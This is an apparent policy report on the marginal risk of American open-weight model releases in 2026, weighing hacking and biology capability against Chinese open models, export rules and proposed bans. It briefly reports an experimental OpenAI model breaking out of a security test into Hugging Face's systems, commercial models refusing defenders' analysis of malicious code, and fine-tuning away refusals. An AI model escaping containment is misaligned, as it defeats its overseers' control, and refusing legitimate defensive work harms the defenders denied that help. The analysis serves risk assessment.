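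Filtering out whole documents can discard too much good text, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and later researchers have tried to improve on it. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model. Restoring that knowledge took over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as it did after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested another method on models of at most 254 million parameters, which are too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capability.

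Thinking Machines calls all this an open research question and does not claim to have removed biological hazards from the training data. Inkling's model card mentions filtering "to advance safety or other objectives" without further detail. Filtering would have done little to reduce Inkling's marginal risk if, as the company argues, equally capable open models already contain the same knowledge. It would matter much more for a model about to surpass other open models.

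## Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection's Beam, October 2026

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The next day Reflection AI, a start-up founded by former Google DeepMind researchers, released Beam, its first model. According to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), without these two, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one.

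Both models still trailed the best Chinese ones in general ability, but by less than Nemotron 3 Ultra and Inkling had. The argument that a model far behind overall is unlikely to be ahead at hacking worked fairly well for those earlier releases, but it is weaker for these two. As that gap narrows, the case for a release depends more on tests in each dangerous domain.

### Size, training and licence

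Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for any one token. Reflection's Beam has 501 billion and uses 23 billion. Both models can take in up to a million tokens at once, and the companies built them mainly for coding and agent work. Muse Spark Open also accepts images.

Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a model Meta already had, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) indicates. Lambert notes that Meta had already released Muse Spark 1.3 by then. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before publishing the weights, which Lambert thinks lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Someone who removes the model's refusals therefore probably gets nearly the full ability of Muse Spark 1.2.

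Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens and then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks and learned from the results, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*. Reflection also penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens. The company says that Beam matches GLM-5.2 on advanced reasoning tests with a third to a quarter of the computing. It estimated the computing per task as

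$$C = 2NT$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in use for each token and $T$ is the average number of tokens the model generates. The formula leaves out the cost of reading the prompt and other overheads, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. If the saving also applied to hacking, an attacker on a fixed budget could make three or four attempts with Beam for each one with GLM-5.2. But Reflection's estimate covers reasoning tests, and a model can be economical on those and still waste tokens on a long attack.

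Reflection published Beam under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets people use, change and sell the model with few conditions. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, which requires products built on the model to display its name, according to *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026). A company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million (a month, according to Lambert). Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses, and the conditions also cover modified versions and the model's outputs.

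These licence conditions may affect which businesses adopt Muse Spark Open, but they do little to prevent misuse. They will not deter someone planning a crime, and Lambert expects many ordinary users to ignore them too.

### How much the gap narrowed

Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well models complete tasks on a command line, allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The first four scores below come from Reflection's comparison, as reported by Pogorelec, and the last three come from Thinking Machines' Inkling model cards.

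| Model | Country | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 90.6 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 81.0 |
| Beam | US | 80.1 |
| Inkling-Small | US | 64.7 |
| Inkling | US | 63.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 56.4 |

On this test, Inkling-Small, the best of the three earlier American models, is 25.9 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Beam is 10.5 points behind, so it alone closed about three-fifths of the gap. Marshall reports that Muse Spark Open also scores below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, by Meta's own figures.

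The scores do not all come from the same test set-up, because Reflection took its rivals' results from Artificial Analysis and another testing company, DataCurve. Set-ups can change scores substantially, as Meta's and CAISI's very different Cybench results for gpt-oss showed, but the differences look smaller here. GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% in Reflection's comparison and 82.7% in Thinking Machines'. That 1.7-point gap makes the 0.9-point difference between Beam and GLM-5.2 meaningless, but it would not explain a 10-point deficit against DeepSeek.

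The size of Beam's deficit varies widely on other tests. It scored 44.4% on DeepSWE, a coding test, which is about level with GLM-5.2 and 29.8 points below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests bug fixing, it scored 80.9%, according to Constantin. That is slightly above the 80.0% to 80.6% that Thinking Machines had published for GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company could use scores this close to claim parity with almost any competing model. Reflection made a more modest claim, describing Beam as competitive with GLM-5.2 on coding and agent tasks, approaching Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, and behind Kimi K3.

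Lambert judges that the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese open models "roughly by half" in many ways. He bases this partly on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He considers Muse Spark Open the stronger model by some margin, placing it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

That was on 17 October. Six days later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 55 on the index, whereas the previous best open model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, had scored 46. The effect on the gap can be estimated by calling Muse Spark Open's score $M$. After Meta's release the gap was $46 - M$, so if Lambert is right it had been about $2(46 - M)$ before. Kimi K3.1 Pro widened it to $55 - M$. The new gap is larger than the original one if

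$$55 - M > 2(46 - M)$$

which is true for any $M$ above 37. Lambert gives a score of 38 for Mistral Large 4, a French model announced the same week, and describes Muse Spark Open as smarter. By this estimate, the American deficit was slightly larger on 23 October than it had been before the two releases. (The estimate is only as good as Lambert's "roughly", and it assumes that all these scores come from the same version of the index.) Anyone judging the two releases in mid-October still has to use the models available then, since Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro until about three weeks later.

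### Meta's case for releasing the weights

To justify the release, Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it evaluated the model for the most severe risks and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". This is a claim about absolute risk. Meta does not argue in the post that Chinese models had already made the same capabilities available, although it had made a similar argument for its Code World Model (CWM).

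Unlike a comparison with other models, a threshold doesn't become easier to pass when a competitor releases a dangerous model. But Meta doesn't say in the post whether it removed the model's refusals before testing or fine-tuned the model as an attacker would. It refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

Meta published the weights before the full report. It can now do little in response to criticism of the report, because other organisations already host copies of the weights, including the compressed versions in Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*.

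Meta emphasises its extra safety training more than any other safeguard. In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says this training makes the model more robust against misuse when run without outside filters, though it also recommends adding them. The training should help businesses that use the model as published, but it gives much less protection against someone who fine-tunes the refusals away. Meta also released the model with support for further supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in TorchTitan, a PyTorch tool. Competent attackers have other tools for this, so the support probably matters more to people with less experience.

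Meta's reports on earlier, closed versions of Muse Spark show why the distinction matters. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* (June 2026) covers a version that Meta offered only through its own assistant. Meta cites the model's very high refusal rate on hazardous chemistry and biology tasks as part of its reason for releasing it. That is a reasonable argument for releasing a closed model, but not for publishing weights. The risk from Muse Spark Open depends mainly on how well the model performs those tasks once it stops refusing.

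Meta could have answered this in detail. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, and compares the original model with similarly capable models and with Meta's thresholds. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three domains. Repeating the tests on Muse Spark Open with its refusals removed, alongside GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, would provide evidence about both absolute and marginal risk.

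### An outside test of an earlier Muse Spark

The security firm Irregular tested the hacking ability of Muse Spark 1.1, the version before the one Meta opened. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed one challenge from start to finish in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks, while Muse Spark 1.0 had completed none. In many of the other scenarios, version 1.1 carried out useful reconnaissance, and in some it got an initial foothold. It then often lost track of the plan and had trouble combining vulnerabilities to take control of a machine or extract data.

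Irregular had found much the same weakness in GLM-5.2, which solved none of the firm's long tasks. If those tasks included the same scenarios, Muse Spark 1.1 did slightly better than GLM-5.2, the leading Chinese open model of early summer. A difference of one solved challenge is too small to show much, and Irregular warns against treating its results as a measure of performance in real attacks. Still, the results make it plausible that the later Muse Spark 1.2 was at least as good at hacking as GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 would therefore have been a poor choice as the only baseline for showing that Muse Spark Open added nothing.

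### Reflection's second model

According to Pogorelec, Reflection took the checkpoint from which it was training Beam, a saved copy of the partly trained model, and used it to train a separate model for safety and alignment. It then combined the two by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The released Beam is meant to have the first model's skills and the second's safe behaviour.

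Reflection used its second model to make the released model safer, which is almost the reverse of OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. This may have worked well for ordinary users, but it does not measure what Beam can do without its safeguards. There is also no obvious reason why refusals learned by imitation would be harder to remove than refusals learned another way.

Reflection was still testing Beam when it announced the model on 5 October. It planned to publish its safety results in a technical report alongside the weights, and to release the safety tests it had built. Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool* mentions the company's Open Safety Framework, its in-house Iris Safety Evaluations and third-party reviews. It doesn't name the reviewers or give any scores, so it can't be used to compare Beam's safety with a Chinese model's. None of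 the press accounts of the launch attributes a marginal-risk argument to Reflection. The company compared Beam with Chinese models to show how well it performs and how little computing it needs.

Reflection also released recipes for fine-tuning Beam and tools for measuring how fine-tuning affects its abilities and guardrails (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*). A business that fine-tunes Beam for customer service can use these tools to check that it has not accidentally weakened the model's refusals, which is a common problem. An attacker could use them to confirm that the refusals are gone, but the business probably benefits more, because an attacker can find out just by sending the model a few harmful requests.

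Beam got better at browsing the web during a training phase that included no browsing tasks. When Reflection gave it web access, it began sending questions to other AI models and using online services to read text in images, though it hadn't been trained to do either. If training on general coding and agent tasks can produce skills like these, it can presumably also improve a model's ability to exploit software, even when the training includes no hacking, which is a good reason to test for hacking directly.

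Reflection treats hacking ability as sensitive in at least one of its products. In November Dynamic Business reported on Laser, a Reflection tool whose AI agents search for vulnerabilities in a customer's own systems and check what they find. The company offers it only to security teams it has vetted. If Laser runs on Beam, part of its capability can already be downloaded, although the software around a model can greatly affect which vulnerabilities it finds.

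### How each model compares by domain

Muse Spark Open and Beam were both behind the best open models in general ability when they were released. Lambert places Muse Spark Open below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Reflection concedes that Kimi K3 is more capable than Beam, an admission that is more credible than a favorable claim would be because it goes against the company's interest.

Beam was probably behind in cyber too. It trailed DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 10 points at command-line work and by 30 points on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, and an attacker needs both skills. DeepSeek's model had also done well in Moonshot's in-house hacking test, and Beam would probably not have beaten it there with much weaker coding.

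Muse Spark Open is harder to rank. It was near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in general ability, but the same Moonshot test shows that models with similar general ability can perform very differently. Kimi K3 did far worse on the test than DeepSeek's model, even though Lambert ranks K3 above Muse Spark Open, which implies that K3 is around or above DeepSeek's model in general ability. Muse Spark Open could fall anywhere between the two on the test, or outside that range. The best guess is that it was behind or level with the best Chinese open models, because to extend what attackers could download, it would have had to beat both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which produced working Firefox exploits. Irregular's results for Muse Spark 1.1 give no sign of ability at that level, although they concern an older version and a different kind of task.

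This report treats both models as unmeasured against Chinese open models in chemistry and biology. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds, which is the company's view of the absolute risk, not a comparison with Qwen or GLM. Without scores, the third-party reviews of Beam cannot be used to rank it either. General ability is a poor guide to ability in these fields, as gpt-oss's lead in laboratory troubleshooting showed. The missing comparison matters more for Muse Spark Open and Beam than for Nemotron or Inkling because they were closer to the open frontier.

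### Why Meta kept Muse Wonder closed

A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept its weights private. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as the reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

Both reasons are broad. "Security" could mean the danger that people would misuse the model or that competitors would learn from it. "Performance" could mean that the model was too capable to give away, or that Meta could run it better on its own servers. Meta also had an obvious commercial reason to keep its best model to itself, whatever the risks. The decision is therefore weak evidence that Meta found Muse Wonder dangerous. It does show that Meta was choosing which models to open, and that opening an older one did not commit it to opening the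 newest.

If Wang meant misuse, the strength of that reason depends on how much Muse Wonder would have added to what open models could already do. Lambert ranks it behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and describes it as similar to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second to Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index, so a Chinese open model may have caught up with Muse Wonder in general ability within the month. It is less certain that Kimi caught up in hacking, because Moonshot had deliberately left material on cyberattacks out of its training.

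## If an American company led, or Chinese companies stopped releasing

The American releases of 2025 and 2026 probably added little dangerous capability, mostly because Chinese companies had already published models that were about as good or better. This could change if an American company published a model well ahead of the Chinese ones, as Meta might have done if it had released Muse Wonder's weights. It could also change if Chinese companies stopped publishing, by choice or on Beijing's orders.

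### A formula for the added harm

Let $H(c)$ be the expected yearly harm when the best model that anyone can download has capability $c$ in one domain, such as hacking. Assume that $H$ never falls as $c$ rises. Let $c_A$ be the capability of the American model and $c_B(t)$ that of the best other open model at time $t$ after the release. If attackers use the better of the two, the release adds

$$\Delta = \int_0^{\infty} \Big[ H\big(\max(c_A,\, c_B(t))\big) - H\big(c_B(t)\big) \Big]\, dt$$

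The first term is the harm with the American model and the second is the harm without it.

When a Chinese model leads in the domain, the maximum is $c_B$, so the two terms cancel and the release adds nothing. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes much the same argument. He doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities from malicious people once such models are freely available, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The argument holds as long as the available models are comparable in the dangerous domain and access and safeguards are equal. For attackers with little hardware, $c_B$ is the capability of a smaller Chinese model, as it was for Inkling-Small.

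When the two models are exactly level, the result is also zero. But test scores have margins of error, so nobody can be sure that two models are level, and the number of attacks a release adds can't be negative under this formula. Suppose the American model is equally likely to be slightly ahead, in which case releasing it would add 4 attacks a year, or slightly behind, in which case releasing it would add none. The expected addition is 2 attacks a year, even if the best estimate of the difference between the models is zero. Poor testing therefore makes a release look riskier, which is a reason for developers to test more.

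When the American model leads, the release adds harm until a rival open model catches up. If that takes a time $L$ and the baseline stays flat until then, the formula reduces to

$$\Delta = L \times \big[ H(c_A) - H(c_B) \big]$$

A large lead that lasts a month can do more damage than a small one that lasts a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss probably had a small lead at hacking, which lasted about three months on one test. The size of a lead in test points matters less than what it lets attackers do. If both models still need expert help to complete an attack, a ten-point lead may add almost no risk. But a lead of a few points could matter a great deal if it means the model can complete the attack alone.

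### Opening a Mythos-class model in April 2026

AI models' hacking ability improved abruptly in April 2026 with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Suppose a company had published the weights of a model as good as Mythos Preview on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4-Pro.

The best evidence on when a rival would have caught up is in a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China. In September, an American AI developer had reported that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The model was presumably GLM-5.3, whose weights came out on 28 August. The committees add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.

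In the table below, the dates are real but the numbers of attacks are invented.

| Period | Best other open model | Attacks per year without the release | Attacks per year with it | Days | Attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April to 16 June | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 | 40 | 53 | 4.4 |
| 16 June to 27 July | GLM-5.2 | 12 | 40 | 41 | 3.1 |
| 27 July to 28 August | Kimi K3 | 15 | 40 | 32 | 2.2 |
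| From 28 August | GLM-5.3 | 40 | 40 | – | 0 |

The release adds about 9.7 attacks in total. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reduce the figure only slightly, because neither came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. A GPT-5.5-class model would probably have added less, because its lead in that skill was smaller and a rival might have matched it sooner.

The zero in the last row is the least certain part of the table. It is based on a comparison of exploit building, but a long attack on a company's network also takes other skills. If GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview at those other skills, a published Mythos-class model would have continued to add harm after August.

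The table also assumes that a capability is as dangerous in April as in August, which is probably wrong. Anthropic's trusted partners already had Mythos Preview, and people who downloaded GLM-5.3 could not exploit any flaw the partners had fixed before 28 August on an updated system. Publishing the weights in April would have taken away that head start, but it would also have given the model to the defenders Anthropic had not selected. The head start was probably worth more, since an attacker can use a new exploit within days while many organisations take weeks to install a patch.

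### Why the measured lag does not carry over

AISI, the British testing institute, estimated that open models trail closed ones at hacking by 4 to 7 months. The rival in the example took just over four months to catch up, or about five if the count starts when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The number of added attacks is very sensitive to the lead, $L$, so using AISI's range whenever an American company considers opening a leading model could mislead. At 30 extra attacks a year, a lead of 4 months adds 10 attacks, 7 months adds 17.5, and 18 months adds 45.

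AISI measured how long open models took to match closed models released before the April jump. That lag stays constant only if followers make each advance as fast as the leader did, and they may lack the computing power or methods for a big one. Z.ai matched the April jump quickly, at least in exploit building, but nobody could have counted on that in April, and the next jump could take longer to match.

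AISI also measured the lag while the leading weights were secret. If an American company published them, a Chinese company could fine-tune the model and release its own version within weeks. Harm after that point should still count, even though the rival would appear to have caught up, because its version would not exist without the American release. $L$ should be the time rivals would have needed if the American company had published nothing, which nobody can observe once the weights are out.

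Even the lag behind closed models depends on how much rivals can learn from them. The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Federal investigators had found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers in bulk, which they could use as training data. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced new defences against this. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the company said these had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%. Anthropic has a commercial interest here, and it conceded that copying could move to less protected services. Still, if the committees are even roughly right, better defences would lengthen the lag, and openly releasing a leading American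 model would then add harm for longer than AISI's figures suggest.

### What five months could mean in biology

The values of $H$ above for hacking are invented, but biology has at least one published estimate, though a very rough one. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered open models that pass a threshold from Anthropic's safety policy. A model passes if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Greenblatt was mainly concerned with biological weapons. He estimated that releasing open weights at this level would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such open models exist and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse.

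Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster. Greenblatt uses COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people, as his model, and guesses that the open models would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some chance of pandemics deadlier than COVID-19.

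Suppose an American company published the first open model above this threshold, and a Chinese company would otherwise have published one five months later. The release would then add

$$100{,}000 \times \tfrac{5}{12} \approx 42{,}000$$

expected deaths. At a yearly chance of 0.33%, this corresponds to about a 1 in 700 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 30 million people, and otherwise no deaths at all. Those deaths need not fall within the five months. Someone planning an attack has to find equipment and learn laboratory work, so the main effect might be that every plot starts five months sooner and has longer to succeed before defences improve.

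After those five months, the expected toll would still be 100,000 a year, but none of it would be due to the American release, because the Chinese model would have caused the same harm without it. If an open model above the threshold already existed, a second one of the same ability would not add to the toll. Such a model may have existed in 2025. Greenblatt put the chance that o3, a closed OpenAI model, was above the companies' thresholds at perhaps 35%, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on one set of biology tests.

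The estimate of 42,000 deaths is open to doubt for several reasons. The five-month lag comes from hacking, and nobody has measured a comparable lag in biology. Greenblatt calls his estimate quite uncertain because it depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people would attempt a biological attack. One critic pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do enormous damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt agreed that few people would try, but he didn't think anyone could be confident that the number was low enough, especially since one well-publicised attack might inspire others. Another reader thought that 0.1% was too low. The 42,000 figure is most useful for its order of magnitude. Even if it is ten times too high, a five-month advance would cause about 4,000 deaths in expectation, which is hard to call negligible.

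Greenblatt did not conclude that companies should withhold such models, because he thought open weights would probably reduce larger risks later on, mainly the risk of people losing control of AI. Open weights let outside researchers study capable models and raise public awareness of what AI can do. He considered this benefit uncertain and declined to campaign for such releases. He also wanted developers to filter virology out of the training data and to push for better screening of DNA orders. One objection was that safety researchers seemed to have used small open models far more than the largest ones. If that is still true, publishing small models would provide much of the research benefit at less risk.

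### If China stops new releases

If Chinese companies stopped releasing open models, the baseline would stop rising, but it would not fall, because people would keep the weights they already have. An American model below the baseline would still add no harm, but one above it would add harm until another company published a model that matched it.

In the invented example, suppose Beijing had ended open releases immediately after DeepSeek V4-Pro and nobody else had caught up. The same American model would have added 30 attacks in its first year instead of about 10, and 30 more each year after that. But if the American company had kept its model closed, there would have been only 10 attacks a year, whereas continued Chinese releases would have raised the rate to 40 a year from late August whatever the company did. An end to Chinese open releases would therefore make the world safer if American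 companies also held back, and it would make their decision matter much more.

Restrictions on releasing weights might still let Chinese companies offer their models through their own services. A model available only that way would count as a closed model in the baseline.

In July 2026 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened China's wish to protect its own. Policy analysts told the South China Morning Post that the rules might be about to change (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

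Nine days later, President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in a speech in Shanghai, which some observers read as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees. Xi's next point was about risk awareness, security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these with openness. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

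Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would turn Beijing against open releases, because the state already controls domestic platforms tightly and the best models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could. Beijing also has reasons to keep allowing open releases, which bring Chinese companies attention, investment and users around the world and undercut American rivals' prices. If Webster is right, the baseline set by Chinese open models is most likely to stop rising in hacking, where the evidence of dangerous capability is also strongest.

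The government's next step partly fits this. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted technology exports, with comments open until 15 November. In the meantime, the Ministry of Commerce's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies.

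The draft is fairly friendly to open models in general. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, give the commerce ministry's explanation:

- Companies that publish AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, with approval more or less on filing.
- Technology that is already public, through open-source release or academic papers, would fall outside the controls.
- Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but serving foreign users through an app or a programming interface would not.

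However, the proposed bans cover AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and the proposed restrictions cover AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities. A general-purpose model can do both. If officials applied these entries to such models, Chinese companies might have to weaken a model's hacking skills before publishing it, or keep it closed. The open baseline could then level off in cyber while still rising in mathematics and coding, which would make comparisons of general ability even less useful than they are now.

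Chinese companies have so far continued to release open models. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). The account also said China would ban the export of large models trained on what it classes as "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two weeks after the announcement. An American developer can therefore still expect the baseline to rise, but the Chinese government now has a procedure it could use to slow or stop particular releases.

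### If the United States bans Chinese models

American proposals to ban Chinese models would do little to lower $c_B$ in the formula, the capability of the best model available to people planning to break the law, because a ban removes a model only from those who obey it. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee, the attacker behind a series of breaches at South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An American ban would have done little to hinder that attacker.

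The United States had no general ban in late November 2026, though it had come close to adopting some partial measures. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a Commerce Department trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

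The launch of Kimi K3 in July revived the push for a ban. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, noted that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that officials also weighed milder options, including limits on government purchasing and security warnings. It also says that an Entity List designation would effectively block American access to a laboratory's technology, but the case of Z.ai suggests otherwise. Z.ai is already on the list, which mainly restricts what American firms may supply to a company, and anyone can still download Z.ai's models.

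The measures that have advanced furthest concern the government's own use. In October Washington banned DeepSeek from government agencies, and experts expected the decision to influence private companies too, according to The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026). Zhou describes two wider proposals:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese AI models. It would also cover software built on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
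- Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would extend to models substantially derived from theirs.

In mid-October the defence bill was not yet law. The full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only been through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

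In November, the administration considered requiring private companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The plan would cover firms such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Three people described the plan to Reuters, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The two House committees cautioned American firms against using Chinese open models, and the first group of recommendations in their report is about building an American alternative.

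A full ban would have some effect on attackers. American hosting sites would have to delete the model files, and American cloud companies could refuse to run them, which matters for a model as large as Kimi K3. Suppose attackers responsible for a tenth of the harm lost access and fell back on a model at the V4-Pro level of the invented example. An American open model as good as GLM-5.3 would restore their lost capability and add $0.1 \times (40 - 10) = 3$ attacks a year, compared with none without a ban. The actual share could be much smaller than a tenth, since copies would remain on foreign sites and the ban would not apply to foreign attackers.

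Lawful users, including people who defend computer systems, would lose more. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Hall recounts. Under a ban, an American company in that position would need an American open model good enough at security work. Such a model would be more valuable to defenders than it is today, while adding only slightly more to what attackers could already get.

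## What an equally capable American model can still change

If an American model and a Chinese one are equally good at hacking, the formula for added harm gives zero, assuming that every attacker can get and run both models and that both give the same help. In practice, some people have computers that can run gpt-oss-20b but not Kimi K3, and some work for organisations that forbid Chinese software. Frequent refusals may also stop a person who doesn't know how to get round them. These differences can change how much casual misuse happens, but they matter much less to an attacker with some money and skill.

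### What it takes to run each model

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in a computer's fast memory. Its size in bytes is roughly

$$S = \frac{N \times b}{8}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $b$ is the number of bits used to store each one. Developers shrink a model by lowering $b$. OpenAI stores most of gpt-oss at 4.25 bits per parameter, so the formula gives about 62 GB for the larger model's 116.8 billion parameters. The real file is about 65 GB because some parameters take more bits.

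| Model | Parameters | Size | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 14 GB | A computer with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 65 GB | One 80 GB data-centre chip |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | about 816 GB at 8 bits | Two Mac Studios with 512 GB each |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Eight Nvidia B300s or 16 B200s |

Kimi K3 barely fits on eight B300 chips, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a popular program for running models. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more chips for efficiency, but the model can run on fewer.

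A person with an ordinary laptop can therefore run gpt-oss-20b but nothing close to Kimi K3. Muse Spark Open is in between. Meta calls it the first model in its class to run on a desktop, which could matter to someone who wants no record of having rented computers. It would be slow, though, because the computer has to read the 42 billion parameters in use for each token, or 42 GB at one byte each. A Mac Studio can read 1.2 terabytes a second, which limits it to about 29 tokens a second, or 57 if two machines share the work perfectly. vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for Kimi K3 on 16 data-centre chips, and 370 with a method that drafts several tokens at once. The difference in speed matters for attacks that need many attempts, such as the simulated network attack, which Kimi K3 completed in only one of ten runs.

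Other strong models besides Muse Spark Open would also fit on those two Macs. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 594 GB, according to a guide from the software firm Lushbinary. DeepSeek's V4-Flash has only 284 billion parameters. If V4.1 Flash is about the same size, a Chinese model with general ability similar to Muse Spark Open's needs much less memory. The benefit of Muse Spark Open for desktop users may be mostly convenience, since Meta and Apple have already made it run well.

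The main reply to the hardware argument is that attackers don't have to own the hardware. At an assumed price of $5 per chip per hour, renting eight B300s would cost $40 an hour, which an organised criminal group could easily afford. The American cloud company Lambda publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on 16 rented chips. Someone who doesn't need a modified version can buy access to a hosted one instead. When the K3 weights came out, Willison found seven companies selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter, mostly at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Those companies can monitor their customers, but K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits in the British and American tests. Hardware therefore mainly limits people who want a private or modified model and can't or won't rent chips.

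### The baseline for a small model

For people who can only run a model on a laptop, the right baseline is the best Chinese model that runs on the same machine. OpenAI did not make that comparison for gpt-oss-20b. It compared only gpt-oss-120b with Chinese models, and the ones it chose were all far too large for a laptop.

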